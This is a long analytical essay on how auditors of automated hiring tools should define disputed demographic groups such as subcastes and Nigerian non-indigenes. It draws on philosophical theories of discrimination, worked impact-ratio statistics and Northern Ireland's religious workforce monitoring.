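A computer search can find gaps between almost any groups, including left-handed and right-handed applicants, but the auditor still has to decide which gaps are unfair. Philosophers have given four main accounts of which groups matter morally, and a fifth view is that the state should recognise no groups.

Two hard cases help to compare these views. The first is a subcaste inside a listed caste. Suppose 300 applicants come from one Scheduled Caste. The tool selects 100 of the 250 applicants from the caste's larger subcastes (40%) and 10 of the 50 from a small one (20%). If it selects 45% of applicants from outside the caste, the caste as a whole has an impact ratio of 0.81 and passes the four-fifths rule, but the small subcaste has a ratio of 0.44.

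The second case is residents without local-origin papers, such as Nigerians who can't get a certificate of indigeneity in the state where they have lived since childhood.

| Which groups count | The small subcaste | Residents without papers |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that other people notice | Only where people notice it | Yes, and also people with papers who seem like outsiders |
| Positions in a structure of inequality | Yes, if its members face linked obstacles | Yes |
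| Groups with lasting disadvantage | Yes, if records show it | Not clearly, because some are well off |
| Groups that define themselves | Yes, if its members claim to be separate | Unclear, because locals and residents disagree |
| None, only citizens | No | No, but nobody would need papers |

### Groups that other people notice

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard accounts of discrimination cover only "socially salient" groups. Lippert-Rasmussen (2006), in *Private Discrimination*, calls a group salient if perceived membership in it matters to how people interact across a wide range of social settings. Sex, race and religion meet this definition, but having green eyes does not, because hardly anyone treats green-eyed people differently. Perceived membership can matter more than actual membership. In a homophobic society, for example, being thought gay affects many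 of a person's interactions, but being gay may affect few if the person hides it.

Salience comes in degrees, which makes it harder to decide whether an audit should count subcastes. In a village, subcaste may determine whom people marry, while a recruiter in a distant city may recognise only their caste, or not even that. An auditor would then count subcaste for a local employer but perhaps not for a national one. But a national employer's model trained on village hiring records could learn to tell subcastes apart by surname, even if nobody at head office had heard of them.

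Nigerian "settlers" are a salient group, since the label affects jobs, university places and politics. If perception determines who belongs to the group, the applicant whom a committee in Kaduna State rejected despite his certificate belongs in the same group as people who have none.

Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that salience has any moral weight in itself. If an employer discriminated against everyone with an ancestor from Inverness, this would be no better than racial discrimination that did the same harm. But racial discrimination usually does far more harm. People whom one eccentric employer rejects for their eye colour can find work elsewhere, and they will probably conclude that the employer is odd. Victims of a widespread prejudice face it at one employer after another.

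That reasoning assumes that employers have different quirks. If hundreds of firms buy the same screening tool, and it happens to mark down people from Inverness, those applicants can't escape the problem by applying elsewhere. Salience is a good guide to whom people mistreat, but the auditor of a widely used tool has some reason to check groups that aren't salient too.

### Positions in a structure of inequality

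The American philosopher Iris Marion Young argues that the groups that matter most are defined by the positions people occupy in relation to others. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), she distinguishes groups from mere aggregates. Smokers in an insurer's tables are an aggregate, because outsiders have put them together for a purpose and they have no particular relations with one another. Castes are groups, because a high caste keeps its prestige only by looking down on lower castes, so neither position could exist without the other.

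Young borrows an image from the philosopher Marilyn Frye, who compared oppression to a birdcage, whose connected wires trap a bird although no single wire could. In structural inequality, obstacles that look minor or accidental one by one similarly combine to limit what people in a certain position can do, even if nobody intends this. In *Equality of Whom?* (2001), Young uses this idea to argue that judgements about equality should compare groups as well as individuals.

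Residents without papers fit this account well. They are shut out of federal jobs, and they may also pay higher fees at a state university and have little say in the local politics that could change the rules. The subcaste counts if its position limits its members in a similar way, including through how the rest of the caste treats them. Popescu-Sarry (2023) points out in *Discrimination Without Traits* that such hierarchies exist inside other groups too, as when lighter-skinned members of a racial minority fare better than darker-skinned ones. An audit of the whole caste would miss the hierarchy within it.

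An audit of a hiring tool examines only one of the constraints a group may face. The tool's selection rates can't show whether a subcaste also has worse schools and less land, so the auditor needs evidence from elsewhere. Young's groups also have blurred, overlapping borders, while calculating an impact ratio requires deciding who belongs to each group. Kuchem (2020), in *Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups*, objects that Young's approach produces arbitrary categories and essentializes some groups, treating their members as if they shared a fixed nature. The charge of essentialism seems unfair, since Young's chapter argues that members of a group need not share any essential attribute. The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer, because an auditor can always divide a social position into finer ones, and it isn't obvious when to stop.

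### Groups with lasting disadvantage

*A Theory of Discrimination Law* (Khaitan, 2015) starts from what discrimination laws in different countries have in common. According to O'Cinneide's review, *Justifying Discrimination Law*, Khaitan finds them built around an "obsession" with group disadvantage. On this account, an attribute deserves protection if it meets two conditions. It must be either morally irrelevant, like race, or valuable to the person, like religion. It must also define at least one group that suffers lasting, pervasive and substantial disadvantage compared with another group of the same kind.

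Khaitan defends anti-discrimination laws on grounds of freedom rather than equality. As *The Poverty Discrimination Puzzle* (Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen, 2024) summarises the argument, a good life requires freedom from interference, a decent range of worthwhile opportunities, and self-respect. Members of disadvantaged groups who lack one of these tend to lack the others too, and the law can help break the pattern.

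They then conclude that this reasoning also covers the poor, whom discrimination law usually leaves out, and that three other theories lead to the same answer. One holds that discrimination lowers a group's standing in society, another that it demeans people, and the third that it forces them to weigh other people's prejudices in deciding how to live. In interviews they cite, graduates of elite Indian universities said that recruiters asked about family background and looked for signs of both caste and class. An auditor who accepts any of the four theories should therefore consider comparing applicants by class, which New York's list leaves out.

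To count the subcaste under Khaitan's test, an auditor would have to show that its members have long been worse off than members of other subcastes. India has hardly any records that could show this. A group could fail the test because officials never measured its disadvantage.

Residents without papers are a harder case than they were for Young. A family of prosperous traders may have more money and schooling than most indigenes around them, yet have no access to public jobs. Their disadvantage may not be pervasive. An auditor could reply that the test applies to the attribute, not to each family. On that view, if some groups of outsiders are badly off, origin deserves protection, and the audit should compare everyone by origin, including the traders.

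The word "lasting" is also a problem, because an auditor who waited for evidence that it applied would have missed the people who lost public jobs when Nigeria's new state borders made them outsiders in 1991.

### Groups that define themselves

A fourth view is that a people should decide for itself whether it is a separate group and who belongs to it. The UN declaration's article on indigenous membership rests on this principle. The main reason for the view is respect, since governments and colonial powers have often merged and divided peoples for their own convenience. Some groups also want others to treat them as groups. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a religious minority whose members, even those who don't much like the food, want others to serve them meals cooked by their religious rules.

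But how people see themselves can differ from how others treat them, as two examples from Lippert-Rasmussen show. Early Indonesian nationalists, whom the colonial rulers singled out, saw being Indonesian as central to who they were when other Indonesians did not think it important. In apartheid South Africa, some people grew up thinking of themselves as white, but the authorities later learned of their ancestry and treated them as coloured, the official term for people of mixed descent. An audit that grouped people by self-definition would count the Indonesians as a group and the reclassified South Africans as white. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, only the South African case could involve discrimination.

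If the subcaste's members say they are a separate community, an auditor who follows this principle should count them. But someone has to speak for them, and the leaders of the larger caste may insist that the caste is one people. Young warns that attempts to define a common identity tend to treat some members' experience as normal and silence others.

The principle is least helpful for residents without papers. They say they are locals, but the indigenes disagree. Both groups are defining themselves, and their claims conflict, so an auditor can't respect both. Self-definition works better for deciding who may share in something that belongs to a people, such as land or a scholarship fund, than for deciding whom an employer has treated unfairly.

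### Only citizens

The fifth answer is that the state should recognize only citizens, not groups. Young discusses two thinkers who come close to this view. The American political theorist Jean Elshtain argued that democratic citizens must set aside what divides them, and that dialogue becomes impossible once people retreat into fixed groups. The British philosopher David Miller argued that a shared national identity creates the trust that lets groups make claims on one another, though he accepted that excluded groups may sometimes need special representation. Neither argument settles whether a state may collect statistics, because both are about how citizens should conduct politics.

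Treating people only as citizens helps residents without papers more than one might expect, because the state would issue no certificates of indigeneity for officials to refuse. But the state would also have no figures to show whether employers had stopped asking where people's grandparents came from. The subcaste would gain only the hope that caste will fade if the state ignores it. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen, citing the economist Ashwini Deshpande, note that only the privileged are free to be casteless. A Brahmin applicant can forget about caste more easily than a Dalit applicant whose interviewer keeps asking about the family.

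Ignoring groups is even less effective in software. American programmers usually leave race out of a model's inputs to comply with colour-blind law. But as *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* explains, the model can still pick up racial patterns from zip codes, incomes or arrest records.

The citizens-only view is most defensible as a rule about decisions, not audits. A state could forbid employers to consider caste when they hire and still let an independent auditor check the results by caste. A state can also refuse to count, as France does, but the argument for equal citizenship doesn't require that.

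### Does counting entrench the groups?

Some critics accept that the groups matter but worry that counting them will make invented categories seem natural. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* argues that race is a relation between people that institutions create and maintain, but that fairness researchers treat it as a fixed attribute with a handful of values. A formula that requires equal rates for every group also treats the groups as interchangeable, although they have suffered different kinds of oppression.

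The philosopher Ian Hacking called a related process "making up people". Officials or doctors define a kind of person, and the people they label begin to see themselves and behave differently. The definition may then have to change to fit them. Hacking called this a looping effect. Something similar may have happened in Brazil, where more people call themselves preto now that the label has political meaning.

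The American philosopher Nancy Fraser (1995), in *From Redistribution to Recognition?*, applied the objection to remedies. She argued that affirmative action moves jobs and university places to a disadvantaged group without changing what made it disadvantaged, so governments have to keep doing it. The group can then come to look deficient, or as if it always wants more, which feeds the hostility the policy was supposed to reduce.

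Fraser's objection may or may not apply to an audit, depending on what the employer does with the result. Suppose an audit finds that a tool selects few women because it penalises career breaks. The employer can remove the penalty, which deals with the cause and gives no group a special status. If the employer instead keeps the penalty and moves some women up the ranking every year, it does what Fraser criticised.

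The main reply to all these critics is that nobody can show unequal treatment without categories. *Social groups and normative individualism* argues that social injustices typically affect particular groups, and that this distinguishes them from wrongs against individuals. If a bank refused loans to one subcaste and kept no record of caste, each refusal would look like a separate decision about one customer.

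Hanna and colleagues accept this reply. They oppose replacing racial categories with groups derived from patterns of segregation, partly because people would treat the new groups as races anyway. They want researchers to measure race in several ways and to match the measure to the harm. The race strangers see at first glance suits a study of racial profiling. The race people infer from an accent or surname suits a study of discrimination in jobs or housing, and the race a person ticks on a form suits population statistics. They cite a US comparison of five measures of race, each of which gave a different picture of social inequality.

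This is a good answer to the charge that one variable stands in for race. It also requires collecting more personal data and gives a company more results to choose from. Hacking's point still matters when an auditor compares results over time, because a group's results may change when different people start to identify with it.

### Which construction did the harm?

Even if official categories are inventions, a company can't conclude that any unfairness between them is invented too, because people can suffer for belonging to a group that others made up. Popescu-Sarry gives the example of the Cagots, an outcast group in early modern France and Spain. One doctor wrote that their ears had no lobes. They had to live in separate settlements and enter church by a separate door, and could not touch the water in public fountains. Earlobes marked a social position at the time, though they seem a ridiculous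 basis for discrimination now.

Suppose an employer rejects an applicant called Jamal because the name sounds black. The employer's reasoning would be the same whether Jamal was black or white. Singh and Wodak (2024), in *Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?*, conclude that the employer's perception explains the rejection and Jamal's actual race does not. They argue only that discrimination doesn't prove that races exist, and leave open whether they do.

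Nathanial Burrage, a black employee of FedEx Freight, sued the company over harassment by people who mistook him for Mexican. The court sided with the company, reasoning that Title VII does not protect people wrongly perceived to be of a certain national origin. Singh and Wodak note that other American courts have protected people in this position.

An auditor doesn't need to prove that a category is real and can ask which construction of it caused the harm. If recruiters react to surnames, the auditor should group applicants by surname and count a white applicant with the surname Jamal among the black applicants.

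However, this question can have more than one true answer. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants in India. It selects 20% of the 300 who went to regional-language schools and 50% of the 700 who went to English-language schools, and considers nothing else about them. Of the 200 Dalit applicants, 160 went to regional-language schools. The table groups the same decisions in two ways.

| Grouping | Selection rates | Impact ratio |
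|---|---|---|
| By language of schooling | regional 20%, English 50% | 0.40 |
| By caste | Dalit 26%, others 45% | 0.58 |

The tool reacts only to the language of schooling, so one could say that language of schooling caused the harm. No law protects people who attended regional-language schools, and the employer can argue that the job requires English. But if past discrimination kept Dalit families out of English-language schools, then caste also caused the harm, a generation earlier. The selection data can't show which explanation should count.

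Singh and Wodak's account doesn't settle the matter, because it explains discrimination by the discriminator's attitudes, and in these cases nobody may hold the relevant ones. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that no neutral fact makes a variable "racial". Judges who call a zip code a proxy for race are making a political judgement, and programmers now make similar judgements with little legal oversight. In doing so, programmers can also create new classes of people, whom institutions may then treat differently. A company that could decide which classification caused the harm would have a strong incentive to pick an unprotected one.

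The auditor can test what affects the tool's output by submitting applications that differ only in the school, and then others that differ only in the surname. But to say that the gap wrongs Dalits, and not just people with poor English, the auditor still needs a moral reason like Young's or Khaitan's.

### Where the answers agree

All these views except the citizens-only one would support an audit that compares Dalits with other applicants. None of them makes the official list decisive about which groups matter. Dalit Christians, for example, would count as Dalits if recruiters treat them as Dalits or if they see themselves that way, whatever their legal status.

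For Lippert-Rasmussen, group membership depends on how others see a person, while under self-definition the people concerned decide it. The accounts also require different evidence. An auditor can test salience by asking recruiters what they notice about applicants, but needs long-run statistics to show lasting disadvantage. The accounts may differ on successful members of mistreated groups, such as the prosperous traders without papers.

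An auditor may not have to choose one account. Foran (2022), in *Grounding unlawful discrimination*, raises the possibility that no single explanation covers every ground the law protects. If so, an audit could include the subcaste because of its lasting disadvantage and residents without papers because officials treat them as outsiders. But a company with several theories to choose from could find a respectable reason to leave out almost any group.

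## How should an audit define its groups when the categories are disputed?

Moral argument can narrow the list of groups worth counting, but it usually leaves a company some room to choose. An auditor can shrink that room by making the choices in a fixed order, most of them before anyone has seen a result, and by publishing them. That takes seven steps:

1. Name the decision, and list the ways a person's group could affect it.
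2. Choose the attribute and the assignment rule that match those ways.
3. Record each person's group at the finest level that people can report.
4. Write the rules for merging small groups before seeing any results.
5. Calculate the results under several defensible category schemes.
6. Say which findings hold whichever scheme a reader prefers.
7. Date the schemes, and explain every later change in public.

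### Match the label to what the decision-maker sees

An auditor can start from the decision, ask which clues about people's groups are available, and choose labels that capture them. A manager on a video call reacts to a face and an accent, while software that ranks written applications has only names, addresses, schools and wording. Starting from a dataset instead limits the auditor to the labels it contains.

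| What the decision-maker can see | Example | Label that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Video interview | Observers' classification of the same footage |
| Name | Software that ranks applications | Each name's likely group, from census tables |
| Address | Lending by district | District of residence |
| Certificate | Reserved posts | The certificate, plus a count of people whom officials refused one |
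| Language or accent | Automated phone interview | Home language, or listeners' judgement of the accent |

With a complicated model, the auditor often can't tell which clue affects the output, so self-declaration is the best baseline because it can pick up disadvantage however it arises. The auditor can add a second label, assigned by other people, for a sample of applicants. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, note that paying people to classify others costs too much for large datasets. This method can still produce small, good datasets where discrimination probably follows perceived race or gender.

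### Record finely, merge by a written rule

Auditors should record community names in India, and tribe and tribal enrolment in the United States, because they can merge detailed answers later but cannot split merged ones. They should not ask for more detail than people know, since guesses add random errors that shrink the measured gap between groups.

The rule for merging small groups has to be set before the results are known, because a company that merges afterwards can search for a grouping that passes. The rule should include a minimum group size, a way to choose which group a smaller one joins, and a method for counting people who give two answers. It should not depend on selection rates. For example, communities with fewer than 30 applicants could join the other small communities in the same official category. Adding them to the largest community would be worse because its results would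 hide theirs.

The figure of 30 is used because selection rates measured in small groups are imprecise. Suppose a tool selects 50% of the majority, so another group needs a rate of at least 40% to meet the four-fifths rule. If the tool selects 20 of 100 people in a group, the 95% interval for the group's true selection rate runs from about 13% to 29%. Intervals calculated this way include the true rate at least 95% of the time. The whole interval is below 40%, so the tool clearly fails the rule for that group. If it selects 3 of 15 people, the rate is still 20%, but the interval runs from about 4% to 48%, so the tool could be selecting almost nobody from the group or selecting its members nearly as often as the majority.

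With 6 of 30 applicants selected, the interval is 8% to 39%, which is just low enough to show a failure, since all of it is below 40%. Smaller gaps take far more applicants to detect. A group with a 35% selection rate would need about 350 applicants before its whole interval fell below 40%.

Before merging a small group into a larger one, the auditor should try pooling the group's results over several years or across employers that use the same tool. Pooling is risky if the tool has changed or the jobs differ, but it lets the auditor report on the group separately. If the auditor still has to merge the group, the regulator should receive the separate figures in confidence.

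### Three schemes for the same 1,000 applicants

In the example of 1,000 applicants, the tool selects 50% of A, 45% of B1, 20% of B2 and 50% of B3. Suppose the regulator's list has only A and B, while community organisations say that B1 and B2 are one people and B3 another. The applicants identify themselves using all four groups. The intervals in the table are for the impact ratio and allow for chance in both groups' selection rates.

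| Scheme | Worst-off group | Impact ratio | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's list: A; B | B, 160 of 400 | 0.80 | 0.69–0.92 | Passes narrowly, and could be a failure |
| Community organisations' list: A; B1 with B2; B3 | B1 with B2, 110 of 300 | 0.73 | 0.62–0.87 | Fails, but could be a pass |
| Applicants' answers: A; B1; B2; B3 | B2, 20 of 100 | 0.40 | 0.27–0.60 | Fails clearly |

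The tool passes under the regulator's list, but that result depends on the choice of scheme. Under every scheme, the group containing B2 does worse than A, by 10, 13 or 30 percentage points depending on the scheme, and none of these gaps is plausibly due to chance. The detailed scheme also shows that most of B's shortfall is in B2. If the tool had selected everyone in B at A's rate, it would have picked 40 more people, 30 of them from B2. B1's shortfall is small enough that it could be due to chance.

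A finding doesn't have to appear under every possible list of groups to be valid. Otherwise a company could dismiss any finding by adding a list that counts B2 as part of the majority, which gives a ratio of 0.98. Splitting a group never raises the lowest impact ratio, because the worst part of the group does no better than its average and the best part does no worse. A tool that passes with the most detailed groups therefore passes under every list that merges them. But a tool can pass on a broad list and still fail for groups inside it, so that pass should not cancel a failure on a more detailed list, provided the failure is too large to attribute to chance.

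A classification scheme is defensible if someone other than the company, such as a statistics office, a court or a community organisation, already uses it for a serious purpose. Three or four schemes are usually enough. Each needs a date, because official lists of categories change. When a list changes, the auditor should publish a year of results under both the old and new versions, so that readers can tell whether a difference comes from the tool or the list.

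### Northern Ireland's monitoring

Northern Ireland has monitored the religious make-up of workforces since 1990, under a 1989 law. McCrudden, Muttarak and colleagues report in *Affirmative Action without Quotas in Northern Ireland* that Catholics and Protestants had largely worked for different firms, and that Catholic unemployment had been two to three times as high as Protestant unemployment.

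*The Fair Employment and Treatment (Northern Ireland) Order 1998* recognises only two communities, Protestant and Roman Catholic. Any employer in Northern Ireland with more than ten full-time staff must register with the regulator, the Equality Commission, and report the sex and "community background" of its staff and applicants each year. At least every three years, it must also review whether both communities have "fair participation" in its jobs.

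In Northern Ireland, an employer first asks people which community they belong to, not their faith. If someone doesn't answer, the employer may infer their community using what the regulations call a residuary method. The *Fair Employment (Monitoring) Regulations (Northern Ireland) 1999* list the permitted clues, which include names, address, schools, sports, clubs, and whether a referee is a clergyman or teaches at a particular school. Most clues count only if they are "considerably more likely" in one community than in the other, but a school counts if one community's children were just more likely to attend it.

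The schedule on *Residuary Methods of Determining the Community to which Persons belong* put proxy inference into law long before software did it. When clues to a person's community conflict, the schedule gives more weight to those that are rarer in the other community. Suppose an applicant has a typically Protestant surname but plays Gaelic football, a mostly Catholic sport. If one Catholic in ten has such a surname and one Protestant in a hundred plays the sport, the employer should treat the applicant as Catholic.

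This guesswork affects only people who don't name a community, including some who answered the question. Invest NI (2025), a public body that promotes business, tells applicants that it can still assign them to a community if they tick the box for neither. It says the law requires this, although the regulations as first made say only that an employer "may" do so. The method makes sense if recruiters discriminate by perceived community, since a recruiter may infer an applicant's community from a school's name, whether or not the applicant still goes to church. An auditor who uses this method should report the guessed labels separately, so that readers can see whether a gap depends on them.

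Disclosing a person's monitoring answer or their employer's classification of them is an offence, with narrow exceptions, punishable by a fine of up to £5,000. Knowingly giving false information carries the same maximum fine. Employees can find out how their employer has classified them and have mistakes corrected. Although individual classifications are confidential, the Commission names each employer with more than 25 staff and publishes the make-up of its workforce.

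The Catholic share of the monitored workforce, excluding people whom employers could not classify, rose from 34.9% in 1990 to 40.3% in 2001 and 50.5% in 2023, according to the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland's *Fair Employment Monitoring Report No.34*. From 1990 to 2011 it rose by 11.4 points. In the censuses, the Catholic share of people working or looking for work rose by 7.6 points, from 40% in 1991 to 47.6% in 2011. This suggests that about two-thirds of the increase in the monitored share over that period came from a changing population, and that the gap between the two shares shrank from about five points to little more than one. The comparison is rough because the 1990 figure covers only full-time staff at larger employers.

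The overall share also hides differences between sectors. In 2023, Catholics made up 58% of construction workers but only 27% of staff in security-related public bodies.

It is harder to tell how much the monitoring itself achieved. McCrudden and colleagues compared employers that had agreed with the Commission to recruit more of the under-represented community to employers that hadn't. Voluntary agreements were associated with significant improvement for both Catholics and Protestants, while legally enforceable ones had no significant effect. But employers that signed voluntarily may already have been more willing to change, and the researchers suggest that the threat of enforcement may also have helped persuade them. Employers without agreements changed too, and far fewer of them had an almost entirely Catholic or Protestant workforce in 2005 than in 1990.

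### What critics say about the two communities

Secularists object that the state assigns a religious community to people who have left religion. The National Secular Society's *Northern Ireland* (2019) complains that the assignment depends on whether someone's parents took them to church or which school they attended. *Fair employment monitoring a stark reminder for NI employers* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports criticism that the residuary method is out of step with the growth of integrated schools, where Catholic and Protestant children learn together.

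The census, which supplies the benchmark for employers' returns, is also disputed. Since 2001 it has asked people without a religion which one they were brought up in, and officials estimate an answer for those who leave both questions blank. David Ford, then leader of the cross-community Alliance Party, called this "a sad example of how public agencies can inadvertently promote sectarianism", according to the University of Birmingham's *A Political Count* (2018). Twenty years later, the Alliance Party's *Disappointing census still seeks to pigeonhole people's backgrounds, says Armstrong* (2021) made a similar complaint.

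The critics' best evidence is the growing number of people who fit neither category. The Irish News' *Workforce monitoring should extend beyond traditional communities* (2015) reported that employers could not determine the community of 7.8% of employees, most of them migrant workers. By 2023 the figure was 16.2%. The Catholic share of the workforce would be 58% if these employees were all Catholic and 42% if they were all Protestant. Neither is likely, but the 50.5% figure covers a shrinking part of the workforce.

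The rule on schools covers those outside Northern Ireland, so read literally it would let an employer use a Polish worker's attendance at a mostly Catholic school in Poland as evidence that he belongs to Northern Ireland's Catholic community. If the employer leaves him out instead, the monitoring can't show how migrants fare. In 2015 the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland was already asking for nationality and ethnicity to be added, and its *Workforce monitoring reform* repeats the request, but the law still names only two communities. The fixed list made 30 years of figures comparable, but it also left the regulator without data on the groups most exposed to the recent rise in racist hate crime. A law that required a review of the list every ten years, perhaps alongside the census, might have avoided this.

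### Should a label bring its owner any benefit?

Employees in Northern Ireland have little reason to misreport their community in monitoring, because the law does not let employers reserve jobs for either community. The main exception was the police, which for ten years from 2001 had to recruit equal numbers of Catholics and non-Catholics, so the label could decide who got a job.

The main argument for keeping audit labels separate from personal benefits is accuracy. In colonial Punjab and modern China, benefits changed which group people said they belonged to, and the shift was large enough to alter an audit's result. Separation also protects applicants, because a recruiter who never sees the labels can't use them against anyone.

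There are good arguments against strict separation. Someone who gains nothing from answering and fears a leak may well leave the question blank. If an audit finds that a tool has wrongly rejected people from B2, strict separation prevents the company from identifying them so that it can reconsider them. Applicants in countries with quotas also have to state their group twice, and the two answers may differ.

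Separation should be the default because false labels undermine the whole audit, while the other problems have partial solutions. After a bad result, the company can fix the tool and rerun every rejected application without using labels. If it owes compensation to particular people, they can come forward and prove their claims without anyone opening the audit file.

### Why companies don't have the data

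Many companies that want to audit their systems lack group labels. In *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations who worked on fairness or the rules around it. Most were at technology companies, and four in five were in the United States. Almost all called access to demographic data a significant barrier. Their companies usually had data on sex and age, but few outside employment, healthcare and some financial services had any on race.

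Companies generally avoided collecting data on race, partly because of the legal risk. EU law treats race as a special category of data, although few interviewees thought this ruled out collecting it. Privacy teams also asked whether a project needed the data, which is hard to show before an audit has found out whether there is a problem. Some companies also avoided guessing people's race, partly because users who asked for their data might have a right to see the guess. Outside auditors and firms that sell software to other businesses had the least access to data on race.

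Companies may also prefer not to know whether their systems discriminate. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that a company exposes itself to lawsuits if it discovers discrimination and has no plan to fix it.

A legal duty removes several of these obstacles. The Equality Commission for Northern Ireland tells employers that they don't need people's consent to process monitoring data, because the law requires it. But a duty does not guarantee that people will answer. Northern Ireland exempted teachers from its fair employment law until May 2024. The Integrated Education Fund's *All change?* (2025) cites an Ulster University study that found employing authorities had made little progress since then and few school staff had completed the forms. The available data are incomplete, but they suggest that very few Catholics teach in the state's mainly Protestant schools and very few Protestants teach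 in Catholic ones.

Collecting the data also carries risks. Andrus and Villeneuve discuss harms to individuals, who may be put in the wrong category or have their data leaked or used for purposes they never agreed to, and to communities, which may face more surveillance and lose their say over what counts as unfair treatment. Governments can use such data to find people to detain or deport. Even where a company does not record immigration status, someone may be able to infer it from birthplace and language.

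The risks of collecting demographic data are greatest where categories are most disputed. Andrus and Villeneuve suggest privacy technology and governance that gives the people in the data a say. LinkedIn's encrypted calculations show that the technology can work at scale, but they don't help a community that distrusts the company asking the questions. An auditor should not collect labels if a leak could endanger lives or if nobody has committed to act on the results. The auditor can still test a hiring tool without anyone's personal data by submitting invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

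### Who should decide

A regulator can impose the same classification schemes on every company, so that none can choose its own. But it answers to a government, which can change its policy or underfund it. In March 2026 the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland had 60 permanent staff against a planned 131, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026). It still processed 4,024 monitoring returns that year and secured the conviction of the Bank of Ireland. It achieved or made substantial progress on 15 of its objectives, but made much less progress than planned in six other areas and none in one. Employers can also lobby a regulator for broad categories and generous exclusions.

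A statistics office knows how to test questions and can supply population benchmarks. But politicians can order it to drop a question, as the US government proposes to do for race in 2030, or to withhold the answers, as India did after 2011.

Community organisations know which distinctions matter and what names people use, but their leaders may gain from a larger count or from leaving out people they don't want as members, as Cherokee voters did with the Freedmen. The auditor understands the tool best but is usually paid by the company, which may affect how the auditor defines the groups.

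Anyone who defines the groups can be biased, so it makes sense to divide the job. Community organisations, including rival ones, could propose names and boundaries. The statistics office could keep a dated list of the names and the schemes for combining them. The regulator could choose the schemes that every audit must use and set the minimum group size. The auditor could add a scheme but not drop one, and the audited company would have no say. Anyone trying to rig the result would then have to influence several bodies in public.

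This won't work where one government controls both offices and denies that a minority exists. In that case, the auditor should add the community's own categories and say that they are unofficial.

### Three objections

Using several schemes lets critics pick the worst result, which always comes from the most detailed scheme. An auditor should therefore fail a tool only if the whole 95% interval for a ratio is below the threshold, not on the lowest ratio alone. In the earlier case of ten groups of 100 applicants whom a tool treats exactly alike, about one audit in six would report a failure by chance using the bare ratio, compared with fewer than one in a thousand using the interval. A critic could still quote the 0.40 for B2 in the running example, but that figure is well supported. The company can't be selective either, since it can't publish only its best scheme.

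One objection to auditing under several schemes is cost. The expense lies in collecting the labels, since recalculating the results under another scheme costs almost nothing once they exist. Northern Ireland requires firms with as few as 11 full-time staff to collect such labels, and McCrudden and colleagues concluded that the reforms did not seem to impose major administrative burdens. Lewis Silkin calls the three-yearly reviews data-heavy and resource-intensive, and reports criticism that the residuary method is impractical for many multinationals without local personnel staff. Recording detailed castes or tribes would also take more work than asking about two communities. Small employers could rely on an audit that the software's seller carries out across all its customers, provided that the audit also reports results for each type of job.

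Auditing under several schemes leaves no clear legal test, and courts and employers need to know in advance what counts as a failure. A regulator can meet this need by naming one scheme for the legal verdict and requiring the others for disclosure only. Companies will then work hardest on the scheme that carries penalties, so the regulator should review its choice whenever the other schemes keep showing gaps that the chosen one misses. Northern Ireland manages with an even looser test, since its law never defines "fair participation". The regulator there compares an employer's staff with the people available for the work, and a shortfall usually leads to negotiation rather than punishment. Employers have less certainty under this approach but also less reason to manipulate the categories, because no single number decides whether they have broken the law.
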